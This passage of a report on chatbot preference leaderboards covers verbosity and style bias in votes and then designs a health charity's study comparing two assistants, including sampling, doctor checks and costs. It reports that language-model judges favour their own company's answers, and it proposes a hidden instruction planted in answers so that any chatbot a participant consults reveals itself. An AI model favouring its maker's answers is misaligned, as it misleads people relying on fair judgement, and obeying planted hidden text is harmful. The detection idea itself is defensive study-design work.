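| PRISM | Characters, with a limit of about 50 words | Longer answers received higher ratings |
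| Showdown | Tokens | An answer won 67% of the time when 2,000 tokens longer, and 20% when 2,000 shorter |
| HUMAINE | Verbosity, apparently scored by a language model | More verbose answers won slightly less often |

HUMAINE is the exception in both its result and how it measured verbosity. Prolific says that only about 15% of winning answers were the wordier of the pair. Verbosity changed the odds of winning so little that a word count would have put that figure close to half. Most pairs must therefore have had equal verbosity scores, which suggests that the measure captured obvious padding and not ordinary differences in length. Under the original study's scoring instructions, models also received top marks for achieving the goal if they offered more than the user had asked for, so a longer, fuller answer could have been credited under "substance".

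The panel may explain some of the difference. HUMAINE's participants had to read several rounds of answers from two models and might have tired of long ones, while 89% of the votes on Compar:IA came after a single turn. But PRISM's participants came from the same pool as HUMAINE's and still rated longer answers higher, although even the longer ones were very short. Prolific could settle much of the question by counting the words in its conversations and repeating the analysis.

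HUMAINE's published ranking does not correct for style, so some of the lead held by its original winner, Gemini 2.5 Pro, may have come from the way it presented its answers. When Scale AI ranked models in November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro shared first place in the raw votes but fell to twelfth after a correction for length, formatting and loading time. Prolific's experimental ranking, which removes the estimated effects of flattery, verbosity and unfounded confidence, moved it from fifth to tenth.

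## Designing an evaluation with better sampling and deeper judgement

Suppose a British health charity wants to recommend one of two chatbots, assistant A or assistant B, to adults looking for health information. A general leaderboard would be little help. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), which compares doctors and language models as judges of medical answers, cites a count of about 11,000 health conversations among two million in published chat datasets, or 0.55%. At that rate, a leaderboard would need about 133,000 votes on all subjects to get 731 on health, so the charity runs its own study.

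### Fixing the claim

The charity should write the sentence it hopes to publish before it recruits anyone. The sentence should name the people, the task and the kind of judgement, as in "Most adults in Britain prefer A when they compare the two assistants on a health question of their own." "A is better for health questions" would be too vague. The first claim doesn't cover accuracy, so the charity adds a second, that doctors find serious mistakes in fewer of A's answers. Fixing both claims in advance stops the charity from searching the results for a group or a question on which its favourite happens to win.

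The target population could instead be adults who already ask chatbots about their health. These adults are closer to the people who would follow the recommendation, but no census counts them, so the charity would first need a random survey to learn how old they are and how many are ill. It chooses all adults instead, and accepts that some participants would not normally ask a chatbot about a rash.

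Evaluators also need to choose the smallest lead that would change their recommendation. If that is 56% to 44%, the usual formula gives 731 decisive votes. Lee suggests estimating the lead from a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes, and treating a margin below about 0.05 as a sign that the study will need around 1,000 votes or a different design. But a pilot is too small to set the sample size. If 56% of 50 voters choose A, the true share could be anywhere from about 42% to 70%. A pilot is useful for finding confusing instructions and timing the session.

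### Choosing the participants

Quotas deal with self-selection, at least for the traits they cover. HUMAINE's results are a good reason to set quotas for age. Education, which HUMAINE did not balance, may matter more for health. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), a small study in urban India, found that education affected how people interpreted a chatbot's medical advice. Participants repeatedly took advice to rest as a failure to treat them. One asked why anyone would take time off work to see a doctor, only to go home without a tablet. British adults may react differently, but a charity comparing a cautious assistant with one that readily suggests medicines should include people at every level of education.

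Long-term illness is another sensible trait to set a quota for, since people who manage a condition every day ask different questions from people with a cold. But three age bands, three levels of education and two states of health already make 18 combinations, or about 45 people in each if 813 take part. A panel may have very few young, chronically ill members who left school at 16. It is easier to set a separate target for each trait and correct any remaining imbalances by weighting.

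Weighting also increases the number of votes needed. If 40% of adults are 55 or over but only 20% of participants are, each older person's vote gets a weight of 2 and each younger person's gets 0.75. By Kish's rule, the weighted votes are then only as informative as 80% as many unweighted votes, so the charity needs about 914 decisive votes instead of 731.

Reporting a separate result for each age group takes even more votes, because each group needs its own 731. Detecting a six-point difference between the two groups takes about 1,460 decisive votes in each, because both groups' results contain chance error. The charity should decide in advance whether it needs to detect such a difference.

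### Real questions and curated ones

Each participant brings their own health question, so that the prompts resemble questions people actually have. Participants may still invent questions, depending on how the invitation is worded. Health made up 12.9% of conversations in HUMAINE's paid study, but only 0.55% in the chat datasets. The charity could ask for the last health question the participant looked up, which would make invention less likely than "ask about anything medical".

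This brings private information into the study. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a voting site for clinicians that tells its users not to enter details that could identify a patient. They acknowledge that this rule prevents them from testing the models on complex cases with complete patient records. The charity would face a milder version of the same problem, because someone who leaves out their medicines to protect their privacy may get a worse answer from both assistants.

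Ordinary questions also rarely include situations where a bad answer is most dangerous. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) describes two. An alcoholic asks how to stop drinking, and the chatbot doesn't mention that withdrawal can be physically dangerous. A parent asks about a child's fever, and the chatbot doesn't mention that a baby under three months old with a temperature above 38°C needs emergency care. Either question might come up only once in 813 sessions, or not at all.

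So the charity also asks doctors to write 100 prompts about rare emergencies of this kind. These prompts test whether the assistants are safe. The charity must report the results separately from the preference votes, because people might still like an assistant less for everything else even if it does better on rare emergencies.

### How long the session should last

HUMAINE required at least three messages, but did not test whether this improved people's judgement. A fixed minimum is also a poor fit for questions that need only one answer. Someone who asks whether they can drink alcohol with an antibiotic may have to make up two more messages.

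The charity could require one follow-up question from everyone and randomly ask half of the participants for two more. This would test whether extra turns change the result, without recruiting more people. With about 365 decisive votes in each half, the study would have a good chance of detecting a difference of 12 percentage points but would probably miss a difference of 5 points.

Evaluators who spend longer on a comparison don't necessarily read the answers in full. Clinicians on MedArena took a median of 55 seconds to judge a pair of answers, which Wu and colleagues present as a sign that they paid closer attention than ordinary voters. But the median winning answer was 4,386 characters long and the median losing one 3,804, or roughly 1,350 words together, which would take most people more than five minutes to read. Only about one in ten comparisons lasted that long. The clinicians therefore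 usually skimmed, unless the clock started after they had read most of the text on screen.

Longer sessions also change who finishes. Suppose half of adults are short of time and prefer A 48% of the time, while the other half prefer it 60% of the time, so that A's true share is 54%. If half of the hurried people give up before voting, the hurried group casts only a third of the votes and A's share rises to 56%. Weighting by age will not correct this unless age predicts who is in a hurry. At the least, the charity should count the people who start but don't finish, and pay them for the time they spent.

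### Reasons for the vote

A vote for answer A could mean that it was more accurate, kinder or merely shorter, and asking for a reason helps the charity tell these apart. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* gives an example in which a doctor and a language model both judged an answer about exercise incomplete. A simple tally would count this as agreement, although the doctor's reason was a missing warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, and the model's was a missing warning about conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

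Most voters will leave an optional comment box empty. On MedArena, clinicians gave a reason for only 153 of 1,571 votes. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, about a fifth accuracy, and about a tenth references and current guidelines. The clinicians who commented may not be typical, so these proportions are a weak guide to what decided the other votes.

Requiring a reason avoids that problem but takes longer, and there is little evidence that writing one makes people judge better. The charity could instead ask participants to highlight the sentence that most influenced them and add a few words about it. That takes less than a minute, and a doctor can check the highlighted sentence later.

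### Fact-checking aids

Participants who notice a doubtful claim need a way to check it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested several kinds of help. People recruited through Prolific judged whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate, and the researchers compared their verdicts with those of high-quality raters. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence score.

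Across all 1,918 sentences, the fact-checking software was right 87.7% of the time and individual human raters 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the software was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the raters' majority verdict. Using the majority verdict for those sentences and the software's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave new groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output for the difficult sentences:

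| What raters saw | When the fact-checker was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% correct | 61.5% correct |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% correct | 64.0% correct |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% correct | Significantly worse than with no help |

Search results with quoted evidence raised people's overall accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the software's reasoning and verdict helped them more when the software was right but misled them when it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not clearly improve.

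The four-point gain is encouraging but fragile. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help, and if all nine were useless, there would still be roughly a one in ten chance that at least one looked this good. In a later round, raters from the same pool had become more practised, which seems to have helped them at least as much as the aid. Without help, they now judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, and the evidence no longer made a measurable difference on the difficult ones. Showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate.

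*CANDY* (2025), which tested people on Chinese misinformation, found larger benefits. In one set of results, the education group that did worst unaided improved from 58.3% correct to 68.7% with web search, 79.3% with a language model and 81.0% with both. For the group that did best unaided, web search alone raised accuracy from 73.0% to 85.7%, and adding a language model raised it only to 87.7%. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) had earlier shown the danger of relying on a model's explanations. In its experiment with 80 crowd workers, people using explanations were faster than those using a search engine and about as accurate, but they trusted the explanations too much when they were wrong.

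The charity should therefore show participants relevant passages from reliable health websites, without a verdict. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of how to settle disagreements about medical errors, used a form that would suit this stage. Checkers use it to give the web address of their evidence and to separate mistakes that would hinder a patient's actions or understanding from those too minor to matter.

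Ordinary users mostly don't check answers, so showing participants evidence makes them less like ordinary users. The charity therefore asks them to vote both before and after they read the evidence. If 12% of participants then switch from A to B and 6% switch from B to A, A's share falls from 56% to 50%. The 56% better describes what people would choose at home, and the 50% better describes what they would choose if they had checked.

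### When a chatbot casts the vote

A participant can paste both answers into a chatbot and ask it to pick one. Wen and colleagues turned away applicants whose explanations looked like ChatGPT's work. This shows that the practice exists, but not how common it is on a paid panel today.

Even a small number of such votes could matter, because chatbots have consistent preferences. Arena reported in September 2026 that language models acting as judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than people did. Suppose participants prefer A 56% of the time, but one in ten lets a chatbot decide. If the chatbot picks B 80% of the time because the same company made both, A's share falls to 52.4%, and the charity would need about 4,600 decisive votes instead of 731 to detect A's lead. If one in five participants does this, A's share falls to 48.8% and B wins.

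The charity should look for signs of chatbot use in its own panel rather than assume a rate from another. The voting page can record when someone copies a whole answer or pastes a finished reason. It can also include a hidden instruction, copied along with the answer, for any chatbot to use an unusual word in its reply. A reason containing that word is strong evidence of copying. This method misses some offenders, such as anyone who uploads a photograph of the screen. The charity would also have to warn blind participants, whose screen-reading software might read the hidden text aloud.

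Blocking all copying would be simpler, but honest participants need to copy the names of drugs and conditions to look them up. A search box on the voting page would reduce that need. The charity could also invite 100 participants to do the session on a video call and compare their votes with everyone else's, although with so few people it could only detect a difference of 10 points or more.

### What experts add

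Doctors know more than most participants, and MedArena lets verified American clinicians choose the better assistant. It verifies them through a professional network or their National Provider Identifier, a number assigned to healthcare providers, and 62% of its users have at least five years' experience. But it collected only 1,571 votes from 357 people between early March and November 2025, and the 95% intervals for the top two models in its published table overlap heavily (1,093 to 1,173 and 1,074 to 1,138).

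Clinicians also responded to presentation, despite their expertise. In Wu and colleagues' style-controlled ranking, bold text had a coefficient of 0.631, which means that between equal models, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text would win about 65% of the votes. This estimate is rough, with a range from 57% to 73%. Correcting for style changed the order of the models only a little. Wu and colleagues also warn that clinicians may favour answers that are persuasive but wrong.

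The bigger problem is that the charity wants to advise patients, not doctors. MedArena's example prompts include one about treatments for prostate cancer with particular gene mutations and another about how to maximise billing. An answer that suits a specialist may confuse a patient. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), the ChatGPT answers that doctors rated more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. For Gemini, though, laypeople put more trust in the answers that doctors rated more accurate. Neither pattern is reliable, because the study had only five doctors and ten laypeople.

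Arena's expert leaderboard shows how much the choice of prompts and voters can change a ranking. It includes only the hardest prompts from expert users, according to Arena's *Studying the Frontier*. In December 2025, Grok 4.1 led Claude Opus 4.5 by five points on general prompts (1,465 to 1,460), but Claude led by 105 points on expert prompts (1,545 to 1,440). Detecting a five-point gap takes about 51,000 direct votes between the two models, while detecting a 105-point gap takes about 120.

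That pair is an extreme case, because Claude Opus 4.5 gained more from the expert prompts than any of the other 138 models. Models that reason before answering typically gained 15 points, and other models typically lost 9. Arena attributes the wider gaps to experts' higher standards, but the prompts changed along with the voters, and harder prompts alone could have separated the models. A difficult prompt also doesn't prove that its writer could spot a wrong answer. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research site, took users' most recent job titles from their CVs as more direct evidence of expertise, but a job title doesn't show how carefully someone checked an answer.

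So the charity asks the public which assistant they prefer and asks doctors which answers are wrong. Two doctors, who don't know which assistant wrote which answer, independently check each of the 200 answers to the 100 curated prompts. Assuming each check takes six minutes and doctors cost £80 an hour, the checks would take 40 hours and cost £3,200. In the study of unsafe answers, only one of the 15 doctors assessed each question because there wasn't capacity for more. Using one doctor per answer would halve the charity's cost, but the charity couldn't then tell how often a second doctor would disagree.

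One hundred prompts are enough to detect a large difference, such as serious mistakes in 20% of one assistant's answers and 5% of the other's. Detecting a difference between 10% and 5% would take about 580 prompts and cost about £18,600. Jain and colleagues' results suggest that software could reduce this cost by checking the easy claims first, but the software would need its own test on medical answers and would also have to detect omissions.

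### Keeping correctness separate

Arena added a measure of factual accuracy in July 2026 because votes may not reflect mistakes that take work to find. It randomly samples pairs of answers, extracts the claims that can be checked on the web, and uses search software to estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the pair. An optional version of the leaderboard combines these results with people's votes, giving accuracy a weight of 25% by default.

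Arena's results support measuring accuracy and preference separately. Arena checked more than two million claims and found only a weak correlation between models' accuracy and preference scores. Most of the models people liked best lost points as the weight on accuracy rose.

For a health study, though, the percentage of an answer's claims that are true is a poor measure of safety. An answer with nine correct claims and one error scores 90%, whether the error is a tenfold mistake in a child's dose of paracetamol or the wrong year for a discovery. An answer that leaves out the advice to take a feverish baby to hospital can score 100%, because every claim it makes is true. Doctors need to judge how much harm a mistake or omission could do.

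The charity should also avoid blending the two results into one score. If the public prefers A and doctors find fewer dangerous answers from B, A might rank first when accuracy counts for 25% of the score, and B when it counts for 50%. Data can't settle which weight is right, so readers need to see both results. The charity might reasonably refuse to recommend any assistant whose rate of dangerous answers exceeds a certain limit, however much people like it. It should choose that limit before it sees the results.

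### Predicting votes instead of collecting them

Another way to save money is to have software predict how people would vote. Arena launched AutoEval, which does this, on 30 July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*. Arena says AutoEval uses a reward model, a program trained on millions of past votes to give each answer a single score.

To rank a new language model, Arena takes real prompts and the answers other models gave on the live site. The new model answers the same prompts, and the reward model scores both answers. Arena converts the difference between the scores into a fractional vote. With the standard formula, scores of 1.2 and 0.8 would give the first answer 60% of a vote and the second 40%. Arena then combines these predicted votes with people's votes on the other models. This takes less than an hour, and Arena updates the score once enough people have voted.

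Arena tested this with a reward model trained on data up to the end of April 2026. For models released after that date, the predicted ranking correlated above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. When two models were more than 10 points apart, AutoEval picked the right one over 90% of the time. The top two models on Arena's text ranking are only seven points apart, so this result does not show that AutoEval could separate them.

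The test is good evidence that AutoEval predicts Arena's votes. It can't show that those votes represent the public or favor accurate answers, because Arena checked the predictions against more votes from the same site. If the site's visitors tend to miss mistakes in confident answers, a program trained on their votes will probably give those answers high scores. Later visitors will miss such mistakes too, so the predictions will look correct.

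Arena can choose which prompts to use, so it could run AutoEval entirely on health questions. That would correct the mix of prompts, but the predictions would still reflect the preferences of people who vote on Arena. The charity could use AutoEval to narrow twenty assistants to a shortlist, a use Arena suggests, but the shortlist might leave out the assistant older people would have liked best.

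### What the study costs

If one vote in ten is a tie, 731 decisive votes require 813 sessions. At HUMAINE's rate of £9 an hour, a 15-minute session costs £2.25. Reading evidence and voting a second time might add ten minutes, which would raise the cost to £3.75.

| Design | Sessions | Payments to participants |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes, all quotas filled | 813 | £1,829 |
| 15 minutes, with weights for too few older people | 1,016 | £2,286 |
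| 25 minutes, with the same weights | 1,016 | £3,810 |
| 25 minutes, with a separate result for each of two age groups | 1,625 | £6,094 |

The charity chooses the third design. Including £3,200 for the doctors, the total is about £7,000, nearly four times the cost of the simplest version. That figure excludes the panel's fees, the pilot, payments to people who drop out, and the cost of writing the prompts and building the voting page.

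If money runs short, the charity should cut the separate age results before it cuts the doctors, because a preference vote without a check on accuracy could lead it to recommend the more dangerous assistant. The charity could also return to 15-minute sessions and drop the second vote, as long as it describes the result as a first impression.

Before collecting any votes, the charity should also write down how it will analyse them. Each person votes on only one pair of answers, so frequent voters can't dominate the results. The main result is A's weighted share of the decisive first votes. If the equivalent of 731 votes gives A 56%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 60%. If the interval includes 50%, the charity should say that the study could not determine which assistant people prefer, not that people like both equally.

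### What a published ranking should disclose

Readers of any preference ranking, whether it comes from a charity or a company, need enough information to judge whether it applies to them. It should state:

- whose preferences the ranking claims to describe, and how the organisers found the voters;
- how many people voted, what share of the votes the most active 1% cast, and how many people started but didn't finish;
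- where the prompts came from, and how they divide by subject and language;
- what voters had to do before voting, how long they typically took, and what help they had with checking facts;
- the results before and after any weighting or style control, with the number of ties, the confidence intervals and the effective sample size;
- how accurate the answers were, who or what checked them, and how serious the mistakes were;
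- how many votes came from software, and how the organisers looked for participants who used a chatbot;
- the exact version and settings of each model, the dates of the votes, and how many unreleased versions each company tested;
- who paid for the evaluation, and what they sell.
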